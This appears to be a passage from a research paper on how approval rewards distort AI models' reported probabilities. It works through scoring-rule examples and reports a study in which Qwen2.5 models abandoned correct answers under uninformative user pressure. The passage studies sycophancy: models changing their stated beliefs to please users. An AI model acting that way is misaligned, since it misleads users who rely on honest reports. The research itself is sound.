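The reported probability can jump further when a user rewards agreement with approval. Suppose a user insists on a claim to which the model assigns a probability of 0.2, and approves only if the model reports at least 0.5. Reporting 0.5 lowers the expected score by 0.3² = 0.09, so a risk-neutral model will report 0.5 if approval is worth more than 0.09 to it.

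Boutilier studies a similar problem with human experts who care about the decision based on their forecast. Boutilier proposes a compensation rule, a payment that, combined with the expert's own interest, acts like an ordinary scoring rule. For the rater who adds 0.2·q, the payment would subtract the same amount. The designer has to know what the expert wants, which is difficult when the reward is a user's approval.

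*Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) measured how far pressure changes what small language models report. Each model saw evidence about a hidden state with two possible values, and the prompt gave enough information to calculate the exact probability of each. A user then disagreed. In some versions, the prompt described the user as a reliable witness, so the disagreement counted as evidence, while in others it was only pressure.

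Without pressure, Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller Qwen2.5-3B chose the right answer 98% and 92% of the time, respectively. Under pressure that carried no information, they changed their answers 77% and 91% of the time. Changing the prompt's style or the user's prestige had no such effect. Real contrary evidence changed their answers 98% and 92% of the time.

Risk aversion is a poor explanation for these reversals. The user's displeasure depended on what the model said, not on the hidden state, so the model had no risk to insure against. A learned tendency to agree explains the reversals better, and training that rewards agreement could produce that tendency even if the reward has no curvature.

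Yang and Yeung consider the underlying belief unchanged, but their evidence is incomplete. They ran the 7B model again without the pressure and copied part of its internal activity into the pressured run. In 300 test cases, this restored the original answer, and the model still responded to real evidence. But because the copied activity came from the run without pressure, the result doesn't show that the pressured model still held its original belief. The 7B model also changed its answer in 54% of cases when told that the disagreeing user was no better than chance, which might reflect a mistake in weighing evidence as well as a tendency to agree.

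A model trained only to resist pressure also resisted new kinds of pressure, but it updated correctly on real evidence in only about 1% of cases.

Researchers could use the urn with 75 red balls out of 100 to separate the effect of approval from that of risk attitude. If they add 50 points whenever the ball is red, a risk-neutral model that pursues points should still report 0.75, while a risk-averse model with θ = 0.01 should lower its report from 0.68 to 0.60. If they instead add 20 points multiplied by the reported probability, whatever the ball's color, even the risk-neutral model should raise its report from 0.75 to 0.85.
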